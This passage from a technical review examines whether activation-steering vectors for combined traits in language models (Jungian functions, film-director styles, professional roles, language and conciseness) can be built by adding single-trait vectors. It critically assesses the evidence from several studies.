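*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* applies this fit to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Its traits are eight "functions" based on Carl Jung's typology: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. This typology has weak support in psychology, and the study uses it only as a list of tendencies to steer.

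The researchers had a larger Llama model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, such as Jay Gatsby and Aladdin. Each target model then played the characters and filled in a questionnaire that scored each character on eight functions. To extract a vector for one function, the researchers took the ten highest and ten lowest scorers, recorded the model's activations while it answered five open questions as each of them, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. To extract a joint vector for two functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and repeated the procedure.

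They fitted twelve joint vectors in each model, first with the two matching single vectors and then with unrelated ones. The table gives the residuals from these fits, converted to shares of squared length.

| Model | Average residual, matching functions | Share unexplained | Average residual, unrelated functions | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 16% | 0.77 | 62% |
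| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 13% | 0.77 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 7% | 0.38 | 18% |

The matching vectors therefore explained 84 to 93% of the joint ones. The fit was worst in all three models for introverted sensing with extraverted intuition, where 36 to 46% was unexplained. It was best for introverted intuition with extraverted thinking, where at most 6% was unexplained.

Some of the residual may be noise, because each vector comes from only twenty characters. A residual of 0.38 means the joint vector has a cosine of about 0.92 with its best fit. If a second extraction from twenty other characters also had a cosine of only 0.92 with the first, the interaction could be zero, but the study includes no such repeat. However, shared data also makes the residual too small, because a character who ranks high for one function will often rank high for the sum and so contribute to both the single and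 joint vectors.

Ranking by the sum also puts a character with scores of 95 and 45 level with one who scores 70 on both, so the joint vector may represent mostly one function. This probably happened in Gemma with introverted thinking and extraverted feeling, where the fitted weights were 1.89 and 1.00. If the single and joint vectors all have length 1, these weights imply that the two single vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.95. The joint vector would then have a cosine of 0.94 with thinking and −0.80 with feeling, so it would steer the model away from one of its two target functions. Gemma's small residuals are therefore not evidence that its traits combine well. Requiring a minimum score on both functions would avoid this imbalance.

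The study doesn't establish whether a joint vector steers better than the sum of two separate vectors. The researchers steered Llama with one joint vector, for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, and both questionnaire scores moved, but they didn't test the fitted sum the same way. Both scores were also above 85 out of 100 without steering, so neither could rise much.

### A sum that beat the extracted vector

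An older experiment did compare the two by their effects, though on word tasks instead of traits. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors that make a model perform a task without seeing any examples of it. One combined task was to name the capital of the last country in a list. The researchers extracted a vector for it directly and also built one from three simpler tasks:

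last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy,

where the copy tasks only repeat an item from the list. In the model GPT-J, the composed vector gave the right capital 60% of the time and the extracted one 15%. The composed vector also did better on six of the other seven tasks, although in one case by only a percentage point. The exception was translating the last word into French, where it scored 6% and the extracted vector 16%.

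Direct extraction may have worked badly for capitals because the model was poor at the combined task, getting only 32% right even with ten examples in the prompt. The same could happen with traits. A joint vector for honesty and tact requires answers that have both, and in Ogasawara and colleagues' data, hardly any answers were warm without being sycophantic.

### Creative Collision: Spielberg and Scorsese

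The other studies of merged personas have no joint vector to compare with, but they examine what a mixture produces. In *Creative Collision*, an ICML workshop paper, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) mixed the styles of two film directors, the hopeful Steven Spielberg and the darker Martin Scorsese. They made each vector by comparing 100 passages from a director's films with 100 neutral passages, and rescaled it to length 1. They then added a mixture of the two vectors at 19 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it wrote short scenes about a moral choice. The styles contrast, but the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.29, probably because both come from film stories.

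A classifier trained to tell the directors apart put the probability that the scenes were Spielberg's at about 1.0 when the mixture contained 0, 25 or 50% Scorsese. The probability was 0.97 at 75% Scorsese and 0.49 with the Scorsese vector alone. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that Spielberg's style dominates, and suggest that training makes the model favour optimistic stories.

However, the classifier could not recognise Scorsese's style even without the Spielberg vector, and Sahoo and Shenk give no score for unsteered scenes. If those scenes also score close to 1, the Spielberg vector may have contributed nothing to the mixtures. The Scorsese vector did affect moral tone, which was scored from −1 to 1. When Sahoo and Shenk steered only at layer 28, it lowered the score by 0.50, and the Spielberg vector raised it by 0.47.

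The tone scores also conflict with the idea that Spielberg's style simply dominates. At a coefficient of 1, the mixture with 25% Scorsese produced the darkest scenes, with an average score of −0.38, while pure Scorsese averaged about 0. Averaged over all steering strengths, the same mixture scored 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative moral content. Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as moral complexity, but the averages would look the same if 60% of the scenes were hopeful and 40% were dark, or if scenes switched from one to the other halfway. Telling a blend from alternation would require scores for individual passages.

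Mixing seemed to help coherence. At a coefficient of 2, perplexity was 8 to 9 for mixtures with 25 or 50% Scorsese, compared with 28 and 20 for the pure vectors. Sahoo and Shenk point out that an equal mixture has a length of only 0.80, so part of this gain comes from the dilution that any averaging causes. Low perplexity was also misleading here, because the text from some of these strongly steered mixtures was hardly coherent. Its average sentence had 280 to 305 tokens, which is more than the 200-token limit for a whole passage, and the cause of that count is unclear.

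### BILLY: several professional roles in one vector

In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025; presented at the EACL conference in March 2026) merged vectors for professional roles to make a model more creative. They extracted each vector by contrasting answers given in a role with neutral answers, averaged the vectors, and added the average at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2. The standard mixture combines vectors for a creative professional, an environmentalist and a futurist, with the futurist vector counted twice in the average.

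They compared it with a prompt that asks the model to answer from all three roles in turn. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on tasks such as finding unusual uses for a mug. The table averages the scores over four sets of tasks.

| Model | Originality, roles in prompt | Originality, merged vectors | Elaboration, roles in prompt | Elaboration, merged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.57 | 4.53 | 4.70 | 4.56 |
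| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 4.45 | 4.57 | 4.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.92 | 4.96 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

The merged vectors made Qwen's and Llama's answers about a point more original and barely changed their level of detail. Gemma's scores were already near the maximum. Eleven volunteers also preferred answers from the merged vectors to those from a plain prompt or a discussion between several models, but they didn't rate answers from the prompt with three roles.

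Most of the gain may come from a single role, the creative professional, since every mixture that included it scored high on originality. Going from that vector alone to three vectors brought a noticeable improvement, but adding a fourth through a seventh brought no significant further improvement.

In a second test on Llama, three language models divided 100 points among five roles according to how strongly an answer showed each one. The table shows the points for two of these roles.

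| Steering | Creative | Environmental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 14.9 |
| Three roles in the prompt | 18.9 | 14.2 |
| Creative vector | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| Environmental vector | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| Average of both vectors | 43.9 | 12.3 |

In the mixture, the creative role kept its full effect and the environmental role fell below its unsteered level. The fixed total exaggerates this, because points for one role must come from the others. Still, adding the environmental vector to the creative one did not measurably strengthen the environmental role, although the activations had moved along both vectors. This may be because Pai and colleagues averaged the raw vectors, so the creative vector would have dominated if it was longer.

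Pai and colleagues suggest instead that the environmental vector supplied the ideas and the creative vector supplied the wording, so the judges mainly noticed the wording. When asked to redesign a hospital, the model with the environmental vector proposed community gardens, and with both vectors it proposed "Fractal Forests" under glass domes. But it also proposed "radiant forests" with the creative vector alone, so this example is weak evidence that the environmental vector contributed anything. A joint vector would be a useful comparison and easy to make, since the same procedure works for a role described as "creative environmentalist".

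### Whether a low cosine predicts success

If researchers could predict from the single vectors which sums will work, they would need joint vectors only for the other combinations. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, conjecture that cosine similarity is a good predictor. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this idea some theoretical support by proving, under two assumptions, that a coefficient of constant size is enough to express two traits together if their vectors are orthogonal.

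The conjecture is based on two pairs and one triple of vectors, tested in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The less successful pair combined a vector for answering in another language with one for conciseness. Its average score was generally lower than that of a prompt asking for both, and its scores varied widely between languages. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a slight positive cosine between the two vectors, whereas the vectors in the more successful pair were closer to orthogonal.

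The cosine similarity between the two vectors is an unlikely cause, because they overlapped only in late layers and were added earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector was added at layer 6 of 32 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. The conciseness measure may explain more. It compares an answer's token count with that of a baseline answer, and some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content. If the baseline was in English, a short answer in such a language would lose points for length. Prompting is also hard to beat for this pair, since models easily follow an instruction to answer briefly in German.

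Kang and colleagues also compared languages within each combination and found that larger cosines tended to accompany larger losses, but they call this evidence preliminary. Larger tests don't support the conjecture. Among Zeng and colleagues' 171 pairs, the group in which a single trait dominated had the average cosine closest to zero. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, nearly orthogonal vectors still had side effects.

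### What joint vectors cost

Joint vectors may fit a combination better, but each combination needs its own extraction, which is the work that separate components were meant to avoid. A joint vector also has only one coefficient, so a user who wants more tact and the same honesty can't adjust tact alone.

Extraction could take fairly little compute. In the Jungian study, a researcher could record all 2,100 characters' answers to the five questions once, about 10,500 answers, and then compute any joint vector by choosing which answers to average. However, the number of suitable characters would fall quickly as more functions were combined. If each of the eight functions were either high or low and the characters were spread evenly, each of the 256 profiles would have about eight characters. Each vector would also need tests to find its best layer and strength.

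As a compromise, a system could keep the single vectors and store a residual for each pair whose sum fails. When a user switches on honesty and tact, the system would add both vectors and the residual for that pair. Ten traits would need at most 45 residuals, compared with 1,024 profiles. This would work only if adding the residuals improves the text and if combining three traits has little effect beyond the effects of their pairs. None of these studies tested either condition.
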